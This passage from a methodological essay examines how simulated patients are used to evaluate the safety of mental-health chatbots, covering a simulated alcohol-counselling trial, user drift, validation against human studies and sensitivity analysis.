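| Sessions completed with the booklet | Adverse outcomes per week, booklet | Adverse outcomes per week, four chatbots | Suicides per 100 weeks, booklet | Suicides per 100 weeks, four chatbots |
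|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 90 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 104 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 114 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The booklet could therefore be much worse than the chatbots or slightly better. Counting the session files in the researchers' logs would settle it.

Even weekly rates can mislead if the patients who leave differ from those who stay. In an invented example, ten fragile patients have eight adverse outcomes each per week and twenty sturdy patients have two each, whatever the counsellor does. Counsellor P drives away all the fragile patients after the first week, while counsellor Q keeps everyone. Over four weeks, P has 240 adverse outcomes in 90 patient-weeks, or about 2.7 per patient-week, and Q has 480 in 120, or 4 per patient-week. P looks safer only because its fragile patients left.

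Clinical trials deal with this by following everyone, including people who stop treatment. Only half of the hospital patients assigned to counselling received it, but Drummond and colleagues kept the others in the counselling group for the analysis. Following people is difficult, and the researchers had lost touch with 28 per cent of the patients by six months. In a simulation, it takes only some extra computing. The alcohol trial's program could have kept generating weeks for patients who dropped out, without counselling, so that every condition covered the same four weeks except for patients who died.

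### A counsellor built to do damage

Steenstra and colleagues wrote the Harmful AI's instructions by reversing the clinical guidelines for treating alcohol problems. For example, they told it to call patients "selfish with no willpower". Every simulated patient dropped out. This is a useful check, because an evaluator could learn nothing about safety from a simulator whose patients thrived under this treatment.

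The results also show how insensitive the trial's measures are. In the first week, patients given the booklet had about two thirds as many adverse outcomes as patients of the Harmful AI, a counsellor designed to be cruel. ChatGPT with the motivational-interviewing prompt did only slightly better than the Harmful AI in that week, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a questionnaire about the bond between patient and counsellor, Character.AI was the only chatbot that scored significantly higher than the Harmful AI.

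The number of suicides differed even less between conditions. The published regression figures imply that one patient died by suicide in the week after a session with the Harmful AI, one after a session with Character.AI and two after a session with unprompted ChatGPT. Thirty patients are too few for suicide counts to distinguish even abuse from ordinary advice.

A cruel counsellor is also an easy test for this simulator, because the designers assumed that hopelessness and negative beliefs about oneself lead to harm, and then built a counsellor that attacks patients on those points. A harder test would be a counsellor that harms patients while being friendly. It might congratulate a heavy drinker for stopping overnight without medical help, or praise a lonely patient for preferring the counsellor to friends. If its patients did well in the simulation, the evaluator would have found a harm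 that the simulator can't detect. An evaluator could also test milder versions of the cruel counsellor, making a tenth, a quarter or half of its replies dismissive, and check that harm increases with the proportion.

For the first session, the regression figures imply one crisis in which a patient expressed an immediate intention to harm themselves with the Harmful AI, compared with twelve with Character.AI, sixteen with the booklet and twenty-three with unprompted ChatGPT. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that such crises were so rare with the Harmful AI because its patients dropped out too early, but all thirty attended the first session, so dropping out afterwards can't explain the low figure.

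A better version of their explanation is that patients ended their sessions early, which the simulator allowed. If each of the Harmful AI's 30 patients sent four messages before leaving, and each of Character.AI's 30 sent the maximum of 48, then one crisis in the Harmful AI's 120 messages would be the same rate as twelve in Character.AI's 1,440. Patients may also confide less in someone who insults them, so a low number of crises could itself be a sign of bad care. Reporting the number of messages as well as crises would help to distinguish these explanations.

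Patients who read the booklet had more of these crises than patients who used Character.AI, so the twelve crises with Character.AI are no evidence that the chatbot provoked them.

### The same chatbot under two names

Suppose an evaluator tests the same chatbot twice in a trial, under different names, with thirty simulated patients each time. Any difference between the two sets of results must come from something other than the chatbot's quality. Companies that experiment on their websites call this an A/A test, as opposed to an A/B test, which compares two different versions.

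On average, 8.7 per cent of the patients in the alcohol trial died by suicide, again leaving out the Harmful AI. If every patient has that risk, two entries of the same chatbot will differ by three or more suicides by chance about 24 per cent of the time. The largest gap between any two of the trial's four chatbots is also three, and such a gap could appear in any of six pairs.

A statistical test can also estimate the role of chance, but it may rely on doubtful assumptions, such as treating thirty patients as independent when they are repeated runs of fifteen characters. The duplicate has the same repeated characters as the original, so its results include the effect of that repetition. But one duplicate gives only one difference from the original, and it takes several to see how much the differences vary.

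Duplicates can also expose faults in the trial. The company behind a chatbot may update it partway through, or the chatbot's name may appear in the prompt that generates the patient's week. The duplicate should therefore run at a different time and under a different name. If the two entries differ by much more than chance allows, the evaluator should look for the fault before comparing any other chatbots.

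### Traits that no conversation can change

A fair comparison also requires that every chatbot meets the same patients. Steenstra and colleagues compared recovery scores before the first session and found them almost identical across conditions, which they take as evidence that all the counsellors started with the same patients. But Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated users who start out identical can turn into different people once the conversation begins, which they call *user drift*.

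They begin with how little a character description specifies. Many people fit the description "a 30-year-old man", so the language model has to fill in the rest, using everything in its context, including the messages from the system under test. In one of their examples, one health coach discusses exercise in technical terms and another discusses it more generally. The model talking to the first coach may start to play a serious athlete, because technical conversations about exercise in its training text often involve athletes. The model talking to the second may play a much less active man. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

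In a real trial, a coin toss decides which coach a man gets, and his past is already settled by then. The coin toss therefore makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. A simulated man has no past beyond his description until the model invents one, and by that time the coach has already spoken. Lin and colleagues conclude that simulated experiments resemble observational studies, in which different kinds of people choose different treatments. The result is

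observed difference = effect of the chatbot + difference caused by drift.

Suppose two alcohol counsellors have no effect on relapse. Severe drinkers relapse 60 per cent of the time and mild drinkers 20 per cent, and the character description doesn't specify which kind the patient is. The first counsellor asks about trembling hands and morning drinking, and 70 per cent of its patients turn into severe drinkers. The second asks about weekend habits, and 30 per cent do. The relapse rates are then 48 and 32 per cent. An evaluator would report that the second counsellor prevents relapse, although the whole difference comes from drift. Drift can also hide a real effect.

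Lin and colleagues detect drift with *negative control outcomes*, a method borrowed from epidemiology. These are outcomes that the treatment can't affect, so a difference in them between two conditions indicates that the groups themselves differ. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about traits such as race or citizenship. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't influence the other answers.

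To measure drift, they compare how often each answer occurs in the two conditions:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of |share after A − share after B|.

Suppose an evaluator asks simulated drinkers whether their father drank heavily.

| Answer | After chatbot A | After chatbot B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| No | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Don't know | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

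The distance is half of 60 points, or 0.30, so 30 per cent of the users in one condition would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. A distance of 0 means the answers are distributed identically, and 1 means the two conditions have no answers in common.

Chance alone keeps the measured distance above 0, as Lin and colleagues note. If a yes-or-no question has evenly split answers and no drift, the average distance is about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and 0.25 with five. Averaging over more characters doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. Entering the same chatbot twice provides the right baseline, because it shows how large the distance is when the conditions are the same. This comparison can't reveal drift by itself, since both entries push users in the same direction.

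Lin and colleagues tested six language models as simulated users. They usually ran 100 characters 30 times in each condition, but ran only ten characters five times for Gemini 3 Flash. At first, each character had only an age and a sex. In one experiment, the users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In two others, a chatbot recommended a book or a film, with instructions to be either positive or negative about it, and the users said how likely they were to read or watch it.

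The users' supposedly fixed traits differed between conditions in all three experiments, and the size of the difference varied widely by model. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at predicting who would be having a given conversation. The evidence is mixed. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, drifted very little when discussing films but drifted more than any other model in the survey experiment.

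Some of the controls in the survey are also open to doubt. Users reported their race and citizenship, and rated other political priorities, such as dealing with terrorism. A real person who had just read about national security might well give terrorism a higher priority while still being the same person. A good control must be something the conversation can't change but that would differ between the kinds of people the model might invent. Race meets the first requirement, but in the book experiment, demographic traits hardly differed between conditions for some models, so they may have been too weakly related to the drift that mattered.

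To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues added details to the character descriptions. They asked the simulated users about themselves after the conversation, picked one set of answers at random from both conditions combined, and wrote it into the description used in both. Then they reran the experiment and repeated the process, adding two details at a time.

The effect on drift depended heavily on which details they added. In the survey, region, income, education and marital status increased drift for several models. Religion tended to reduce it, as did answers to questions about the subject of the experiment, such as whether the user worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. With enough of these, drift fell substantially for many models, and the estimated effect of the statement or the recommendation stabilized. For GPT-OSS-20B, drift hardly fell in the book and film experiments. Long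 descriptions also have drawbacks, since models fail to retain some of the details, and each added detail may make the simulated population less varied.

The alcohol trial specified far more about its characters than age and sex, which may have limited their drift. But professionals who reviewed the transcripts noticed that some patients sounded hopeless in the session, although they had been described as already working to change. One reviewer said that a patient "became less like the original persona description". The counsellor may have caused this change, or it may have been drift.

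Asking about the past would help tell them apart. After each session, an evaluator could ask a separate copy of the patient whether they had attempted suicide before the trial began. The test would use only characters whose descriptions don't mention past attempts. No counsellor can change the true answer, and a previous attempt is one of the better predictors of another. If Character.AI's patients reported more past attempts than the booklet's, by more than a duplicate differs from its original, the simulator would have given Character.AI higher-risk patients from the start.

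## Testing simulated users against real people

Simulated users could respond sensibly to every control condition and still behave unlike people, so an evaluator also needs to compare them with evidence from people, such as expert opinions, transcripts or experimental results. The comparison should test for *operational validity*, a standard that Larooij and Törnberg take from older work on simulation. A simulator meets it if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, in the situations where someone will use it. A simulated patient that is good enough for trainee counsellors to practise with an angry drinker can still be useless for estimating how many drinkers a chatbot will harm.

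The table lists five kinds of test, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | How a simulator with a wrong causal theory could pass | Result in the simulated alcohol trial |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find the simulated users believable | The experts hold the same theory | 3.77 out of 5 |
| Simulated users match their descriptions | The language model follows instructions | Mostly passed |
| Their language matches transcripts of people | The language model imitates style | None reported |
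| They reproduce several known patterns together | The wrong theory happens to imply all the patterns | None reported |
| They predict results that nobody used to build them | By luck, or because the language model has read the results | None reported |

### What experts can judge

Steenstra and colleagues showed samples from their trial to three graduate students and six professionals, including clinical psychologists and social workers. Each read three or four patient files and rated statements about them from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77, where 3 is neutral. They were least convinced that the patient could pass for a real one (3.47) and most convinced that the events of the following week made clinical sense (4.27).

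Besides the conversation, the raters' files contained the character description, the changing scores with the language model's reasons for them, the patient's journal and any adverse events. A rater who has just read that a patient's hopelessness rose because the counsellor ignored him will probably find a suicide attempt plausible. One rater called an attempt after a harmful session "very realistic in response to a not great clinician".

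The clinicians' ratings are limited evidence that the simulator correctly models what a bad session does to a patient in the following week, because a clinician never sees how the same patient would have fared after a better session. Many clinicians also learned in training the theories that the designers wrote into the simulator, so if those theories are wrong, designers and raters will tend to make the same mistake. Steenstra and colleagues nevertheless take the ratings as grounds for confidence that their simulator models "the mechanisms of therapeutic harm, not just surface dialogue".

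The raters' complaints may be more informative than their praise, because clinicians know from daily experience how patients talk. One said a simulated patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie", and another described two AIs stuck in a loop, arguing about metaphors. The trial found that the Character.AI counsellor elaborated on patients' bleak metaphors, but it would have fewer chances to do so with real patients if they rarely produce such long chains of metaphors. The complaint isn't decisive, since the rater who mentioned Disney also thought people might write more dramatically than they speak.

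Many studies rely on this kind of judgement. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that simulated social behaviour with language-model agents. Fifteen relied solely on subjective validation, and 22 used it as their only main method. They also point out that people are bad at recognising text written by AI, and that researchers can make the test even easier to pass by showing raters one text at a time instead of simulated and real texts side by side. The raters in the alcohol trial saw only simulated patients.

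### Matching the description

Steenstra and colleagues also had their fifteen characters fill in standard clinical questionnaires. Each prompt contained the character's full description, including the starting score for every state variable. The hopelessness scores and the answers to a hopelessness questionnaire had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means both ranked the characters in exactly the same order.

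The correlation of 0.97 shows that a language model told to play a very hopeless person gives very hopeless answers. The characters also gave their own names and ages correctly, and the researchers count both among the 26 characteristics they validated. No counsellor took part in this test, so the correlation would still be 0.97 even if the simulator's assumptions about how conversation changes hopelessness were wrong.

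The test is still useful because a failure would reveal a problem. The correlation between assigned and questionnaire scores was only 0.61 for negative core beliefs and 0.65 for preoccupation with drinking, even though the prompt stated both assigned scores. Either the characters don't fully act on these scores or the questionnaires measure something slightly different. For depression, the characters were in roughly the right order (0.87), but their severity categories agreed poorly with the assigned ones (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A simulator that orders its patients correctly but gets their severity wrong will produce errors wherever an outcome depends on a threshold.

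Weak tests can still be persuasive. When Steenstra and colleagues showed the trial's results to potential users, one whose job is to attack AI systems to find their faults doubted that AI patients could represent real ones. After hearing about the questionnaires and the realism ratings, this person withdrew the objection, saying, "I actually take out everything I said".

### Sounding like a patient

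Comparing simulated and human language is more objective. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) did this for depression. They extracted a patient profile from each of a set of human conversations and had language models play patients with the same profiles. They tested seven models with each of two existing simulated-patient designs. For privacy reasons, the human conversations came from actors and crowd workers, not from real therapy, so even this comparison doesn't show how patients in treatment talk.

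| Measure | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average message length | 18 words | 64 to 319 words, depending on the simulator |
| Variety of vocabulary | Lower, with large differences between people | Higher and more uniform |
| Progress in therapy | Over 40 per cent still stuck on the problem throughout the first 16 turns | Moving on by about the third turn |
| Emotional tone | Mixed and often neutral | Negative at first, then rapidly more positive |
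| Words and hesitations typical of depression | In fewer messages, but concentrated there | In more messages, but thinly spread |

The best simulator scored 61.8 out of 100 for overall similarity to the human conversations. Using a larger model didn't reliably help, and the simulator's design seemed to matter more than the model. Mental health professionals mostly agreed with the ranking when they compared simulators at least four places apart.

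For a safety evaluation, the rapid recovery is the most worrying result. If simulated patients cheer up within a few messages whatever the counsellor says, a poor counsellor will look effective. Some of the difference between the simulated and original conversations may be due to the counsellor, since the simulated patients talked to a language model that the real people did not. However, Hoang and colleagues got consistent findings with a second counsellor model.

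The alcohol trial seems to err in the other direction, because its simulated patients die by suicide far too often. Evaluators therefore can't assume that simulated patients are generally too resilient or too fragile, and have to test the simulator they intend to use.

Matching the style of human language is also easier than matching its content. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had small language models predict how particular people would reply to a post or news article, and compared the predictions with their actual replies. They then trained the models on replies from other users. In English, training brought the predictions closer to the real replies in both wording and meaning. In Luxembourgish, which the models were less proficient in, the predictions became more realistic in length and mostly in wording, but moved further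 from the real replies in meaning. A researcher who checked only the style of the Luxembourgish predictions would have concluded that the training had worked.

Even if simulated users wrote exactly like real people, most of a causal theory would remain untested. A designer could tell simulated patients to write hesitant messages of eighteen words without changing how a cruel remark affects their hopelessness. Larooij and Törnberg found the same problem in simulations of social media. Researchers often check whether the posts look real, but they want to know how a platform's algorithm affects its users, which depends on how people react to each other.

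### When different theories give the same result

Suppose half of all real patients stop seeing a counsellor after one session, and so do fifteen of thirty simulated patients. At least three mechanisms, all hypothetical, could produce that rate, so the match alone doesn't show that the simulator is realistic.

| Simulator | Why patients leave | Dropouts, of 30 | How leavers are doing, compared with those who stay | Effect of a better counsellor |
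|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The session made them feel worse | 15 | Worse | Fewer leave |
| B | They feel well enough to stop | 15 | Better | More leave |
| C | They are too busy | 15 | The same | None |

Modellers call this *equifinality*, meaning that different mechanisms lead to the same output. It matters when interpreting a result. If twenty patients stop using a new chatbot, that is a bad sign under A, a good sign under B and probably chance under C. The alcohol trial counts every dropout as an adverse outcome, although Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that people with milder alcohol problems often attend only one or two sessions, however good the care is.

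The main answer to equifinality comes from ecology. In *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (2005), Volker Grimm and colleagues recommend requiring a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once, preferably at different levels, such as individuals and populations. Far fewer wrong models can reproduce all the patterns than can reproduce any one of them. In the dropout example, a researcher could telephone the people who left. If they are doing better than those who stayed, A and C are wrong. A mixture of A and B could look like C on average, but its leavers would include both the best-off and the worst-off patients, which the researcher could also check.

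Human studies already provide several patterns for testing the alcohol trial.

| Pattern in people | Part of the simulator it tests | Alcohol trial |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.0034 suicides per person-year among patients with alcohol use disorder | Outcome rule | About 2 per person-year |
| Risky drinkers who get a leaflet tend to cut down | Change without a counsellor | Recovery scores fell with the booklet |
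| In clinical samples, 26 to 56 per cent of the variation in thoughts about the future is within people | Size of the changes in hopelessness | Can be calculated from the logs |
| Hopelessness roughly doubles the odds of later suicidal thoughts | Link from hopelessness to suicidal thoughts | Can be estimated from the logs |
| Far more people think about suicide than die by it | Choice between events | Can be counted in the logs |

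The simulator does badly on the first two, although the comparison with the leaflet is rough. Requiring a simulator to match all the patterns together also makes it harder to patch. Dividing every suicide risk by 580 would correct the first row, but the patients with the booklet would still get worse.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models in this way on a larger scale, using 30 patterns from 15 studies of how people deal with online security and privacy. Four of the patterns are distributions of attitudes. Eleven are experimental effects, such as people disclosing more on a casual website than on a formal one. The other fifteen are relationships, such as the correlation between people's attitudes to security and their intentions. The relationships come closest to testing the links in a causal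 theory, although a model can reproduce a correlation for the wrong reason. The models' average scores were between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably score higher.

The scoring rule for such a test needs as much scrutiny as the simulator. For the experiments, the score depends on *r*, the rate of the expected behaviour in one condition divided by the rate in the other:

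score = 50 + 50 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(100), for *r* between 1 and 100.

If the agents don't react to the experiment at all, *r* is 1 and they score 50. If 70 per cent of them disclose something on the casual website and 50 per cent on the formal one, *r* is 1.4 and they score 54. To score 95, they must show the behaviour about 63 times as often in one condition as in the other. The formula doesn't include the size of the effect in people, so agents that overreact can outscore agents that react just as people did. Someone testing a simulator for safety evaluations would want the accurate agents to score higher, since simulated patients who overreact to a chatbot make it look more dangerous than it is.

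### Predicting new results

Designers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces patterns they already know, but predicting a result that played no part in the design is harder. Grimm and colleagues give the example of a model of European beech forests. Its designers built it to reproduce the forest's patchwork of growth stages and its layers of trees of different heights. The model also gave realistic ages for the canopy trees, although the designers had not used those ages to build it.

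Schwager and colleagues tested their models on 650 users per language whom they had left out of the training. Published experiments are harder to keep separate, because the language model's training text may include reports of the results. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may reproduce events described in its training text instead of generating them from the interactions between agents. Agreement with a famous old experiment is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with one that was unpublished when the model was trained.

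The safest approach would be to freeze the simulator and publish its predictions before collecting the human data. For the alcohol trial, a researcher could predict how real drinkers would rank several ordinary chatbots on the questionnaire about the bond between patient and counsellor. The participants would not need to be in crisis, and each could finish in an hour. A correct prediction would support the way the simulator models people's responses during a session, but not the way it models their deaths.

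Even a long run of correct predictions would not prove that a simulator is right. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made this argument about models of the natural world in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). Correct predictions can confirm such a model to some degree but cannot prove it true, because the system it represents is open. Modellers never know all the inputs to a groundwater basin, two errors in a model can cancel out, and a different model may fit the same measurements. A patient's life is open in the same way, since his landlord may evict him or his sister may phone.

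The argument also applies to weather forecasts, which people sensibly rely on because forecasters check them against the weather every day. The argument is therefore a good reason to test a simulator and build a record of its predictions before trusting it.

### People and simulated users with the same AI

The most direct way to test a simulated-user evaluation is to have real people and simulated users interact with the same AI systems and compare the results. Two studies did this and reached very different conclusions.

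For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to work with nine chatbots on maths problems or pieces of writing, producing 909 conversations. GPT-4o then played the users in the same tasks. The people rated the chatbots from 1 to 10, and GPT-4o also rated the simulated conversations. Averaged by chatbot and type of task, the human and simulated ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. When the prompt included a detailed profile of the user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, while one with a person cost five or six dollars.

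These are good correlations, especially as the scorer is imperfect too. GPT-4o's ratings of the people's own conversations correlated with the people's ratings at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing. But GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the same conversation it was about to simulate, and the profile could include how the user wrote and which mathematical ideas they struggled with. The higher correlations therefore show how well a simulator can do when it already has a record of the person using the chatbot. In the writing task, people rated all but two weak chatbots about equally, so some of the agreement may come from rating those two lower.

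*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK invented scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers then ran 300 more conversations with language models in place of the human users.

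| | Chatbot alone, given the whole scenario | Simulated users with a chatbot | People with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

People were less likely to name a relevant condition with the chatbots than without them. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means that at most just under half of the control group did so. An evaluator who compared that figure with the simulated users' 60.7 per cent would have wrongly concluded that the chatbots help people recognise their condition.

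The simulated users' results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated users did ten percentage points better at choosing the level of care in one scenario than in another, people did only two or three points better. How well simulated users named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well people did. Each combination of chatbot and scenario had ten simulated users. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, while people's choices varied much more.

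Conversations with real people went wrong in ways the simulation seems to have missed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In nine of those, the person never mentioned any more symptoms. People also failed to use good advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but their users named one only about half as often. A simulator for this purpose therefore needs to model how what a person experiences affects what they tell the chatbot, and how the chatbot's advice affects their decision. The simulated users had only a simple prompt, so a more careful design might have done better.

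Dou and colleagues predicted how highly people would rate a chatbot, while Bean and colleagues tried to predict what people would decide after using one. The outcomes in the alcohol trial are much more like those decisions, except that they occur up to a week later and depend on the patient's state of mind. Dou and colleagues' successful predictions for maths and writing therefore give the trial little support. The failure with medical advice is a reason for doubt, since Bean and colleagues' simulated users didn't even predict decisions that people made minutes after a conversation.

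### What a test of the suicide link would need

To test the link from hopelessness to suicide, a researcher would start with a prediction from the simulator, such as that patients' risk of suicide doubles in weeks when their hopelessness is above the group's midpoint. The researcher would then ask people with alcohol problems about their hopelessness every week and record who died. By a standard formula, the study would need about 65 suicides to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled risk. At the suicide rate among Norwegian patients, that means following about 19,000 people for a year and collecting about a million weekly questionnaires.

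Even this enormous study would test only prediction, not causation. The researchers would also have a duty to help anyone who reported severe hopelessness, and that help could prevent the deaths they were trying to predict.

Suicide attempts are easier to study. In a group like the German inpatients, 65 of 260 people would attempt suicide within a year. To follow 260 people, the researchers would have to recruit about 460 if they lost the same share of participants as the German study did. The result might not apply to drinkers who aren't in crisis.

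Suicidal thoughts are even more common, but hopelessness seems to predict them more reliably than it predicts attempts. A simulator that passed a test on thoughts could therefore still be wrong about attempts and deaths.

Rare outcomes are also a problem inside the simulator. If its designers corrected the death rate to match the Norwegian one, they would need about a million simulated weeks to see 65 suicides. They could avoid this by having the simulator record a probability of suicide each week instead of deciding whether one occurs. An explicit equation gives that probability directly. If a language model selects events from a list, the designers can only estimate the probability by rerunning the same week many times, which is impractical for a risk of about 7 in 100,000.

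The link from the chatbot to hopelessness is much easier to test, because a randomised trial comparing two chatbots would need only a few hundred people. The designers could publish the simulator's predicted difference in hopelessness before enrolment began.

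## Varying the numbers and the wording

Few evaluators can wait for human studies to measure the numbers their simulators need, so they have to guess many of them. They can test how much these guesses matter with a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they change the simulator's inputs and measure how much the result changes. If chatbot A comes out safer than chatbot B with every plausible set of numbers, evaluators can rank the two without knowing which set is right.

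The evaluator first decides which conclusion has to hold up, then lists every input that somebody had to choose and gives each one a defensible range. They then run the simulator with values drawn from across those ranges and report the share of runs in which the conclusion held.

The most important result of a safety evaluation is usually the ranking of the systems, which can be stable even when the scores are not. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI agents that serve simulated customers, replaced one cooperative customer with six kinds that differed in patience, assertiveness and cooperativeness. The average score fell by 42 per cent, but the twelve versions of the agent, some of them impaired, stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of that stability was easy to achieve, because the impaired versions all scored zero and every working version scored more.

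### Two guesses about two chatbots

In the example of chatbots A and B, the user starts at 4 for hopelessness and 3 for isolation, and after two sessions hopelessness is 2 with A and still 4 with B. Suppose the outcome rule is a weighted sum,

risk = *w* × hopelessness + (1 − *w*) × isolation,

and that isolation changes by *k* points per session, upwards with A and downwards with B. The designer has guessed both *w* and *k*. After two sessions,

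A's risk = 2*w* + (3 + 2*k*)(1 − *w*)

B's risk = 4*w* + (3 − 2*k*)(1 − *w*)

A's risk − B's risk = −2*w* + 4*k*(1 − *w*).

A is safer when the difference is negative.

The weight *w* must be between 0 and 1, and the human evidence doesn't narrow it further. If *k* is 0, the chatbots don't affect isolation, and if it is above 1, the scores fall outside the five-point scale. So both vary from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely.

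A is then safer whenever *w* is greater than 2*k* ÷ (1 + 2*k*), which is true for ½ ln 3, or about 55 per cent, of all combinations. The average difference in risk is exactly zero. The ranking is close to a coin toss, but an evaluator who had used only one pair of numbers would have reported a clear winner.

The 55 per cent is a share of the space, and it is the probability that A is safer only if the ranges express what the evaluator believes about *w* and *k*. Narrower ranges would give a firmer answer, which makes it tempting to narrow them. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) warns that modellers who get an inconveniently wide spread of results may "massage" the input ranges until the results look better. Writing down the ranges, with reasons, before the first run makes this harder.

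### Changing one number at a time

The most common kind of sensitivity analysis starts from the designer's preferred values and changes one input at a time. Suppose the designer prefers *w* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, and considers *w* = 0.5 and *k* = 1 as alternatives.

| *w* | *k* | A's risk − B's risk | Safer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.44 | A |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.80 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.60 | A |
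| 0.5 | 1 | +1.00 | B |

An evaluator who changes one number at a time sees only the first three rows and reports that A is safer throughout. Changing both numbers reverses the ranking. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A lower *w* gives isolation more weight, so the speed at which isolation changes matters more. If *w* were 1, *k* would have no effect.

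Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the combinations of three inputs as a cube with the preferred values at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches only points within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, so it never reaches the corners. This ball fills about half the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube.

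The figure is a little unfair to one-at-a-time variation, since any sample small enough to run leaves most of a ten-dimensional space empty. But a random sample at least includes combinations in which several inputs are far from their preferred values. *Which sensitivity analysis method should I use for my agent-based model?* (2016) nevertheless recommends starting with an extended version of one-at-a-time variation, because it helps to uncover the mechanisms in a model. Varying *k* alone is a good way to learn what *k* does, but it is weak evidence that a ranking is robust.

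### Screening inputs and dividing up the variance

*Morris screening* repeats the one-at-a-time exercise from many random starting points. At each point, the evaluator moves one input by a fixed step and calculates its *elementary effect*:

elementary effect = (result after the step − result before it) ÷ size of the step.

The average size of an input's effects, ignoring sign, measures its influence. If the effects vary a lot between starting points, the input interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect. In the chatbot example, the effect of *w* is −2 − 4*k*, so its size ranges from 2 to 6 and averages 4. The effect of *k* is 4(1 − *w*), which ranges from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The weight *w* therefore has twice the influence of *k*, and both effects vary because the two inputs interact.

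Screening takes only *r*(*p* + 1) runs for *p* inputs and *r* starting points, and *r* is usually between 4 and 10. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, screened the eight inputs of a simple flood model in 45 runs and found that three of them, including the width of the river, had negligible influence.

*Sobol indices* are more exact. They divide the variance of the result among the inputs, and the index for input *X* and result *Y* is

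*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) ÷ Var(*Y*).

To find the weight's share of the variance, we hold *w* fixed and average the difference in risk over all values of *k*, which gives 2 − 4*w*. As *w* runs from 0 to 1, this average has a variance of 4/3. The difference in risk has a total variance of 16/9, so the weight alone explains 4/3 ÷ 16/9, or three quarters, of it. The same steps for *k* give an average of 2*k* − 1, a variance of 1/3 and a share of 3/16. The remaining 1/16 is due to the interaction between *w* and *k*. An input's *total index* is its own share plus the share due to its interactions, which is 13/16 for *w* and 1/4 for *k*.

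These shares describe the size of the difference between the chatbots. An evaluator who cares only about the ranking can apply the same formula to a result that is 1 when A is safer and 0 when B is.

| Result analysed | *w* alone | *k* alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in risk | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Which chatbot is safer | 60% | 13% | 27% |

The interaction looks negligible in the first row but accounts for more than a quarter of the variance in the second, so analysing the conclusion itself is worthwhile.

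The indices also help researchers decide which human evidence to collect. If a study showed that *w* was above 0.5, A would be safer in 91 per cent of the remaining combinations, compared with only 19 per cent if *w* was below 0.5. Knowing whether *k* was high or low would leave the ranking much less certain, with A safer in 41 per cent of combinations for high values and 69 per cent for low ones. A research team with money for only one study should therefore use it to estimate the weight, *w*.

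Precise Sobol indices require many runs. The standard method needs *N*(*P* + 2) runs for *P* inputs and *N* samples, according to *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018). With ten inputs and a thousand samples, that is 12,000 runs, whereas Morris screening with ten starting points takes 110. Modellers therefore often screen first and calculate Sobol indices only for the inputs that screening finds influential. Free software such as the SALib package, which *SSRCA* (2025) uses for agent-based models, does the sampling and the arithmetic.

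### Three inputs out of 940

Sensitivity analyses of large simulators often find that a few inputs account for most of the variation in the output. The British government moved towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020 partly because of CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London with 940 input parameters. In a 2021 analysis, researchers selected 60 of these parameters with help from the model's developers, cut them to 19 after exploratory runs, and then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios.

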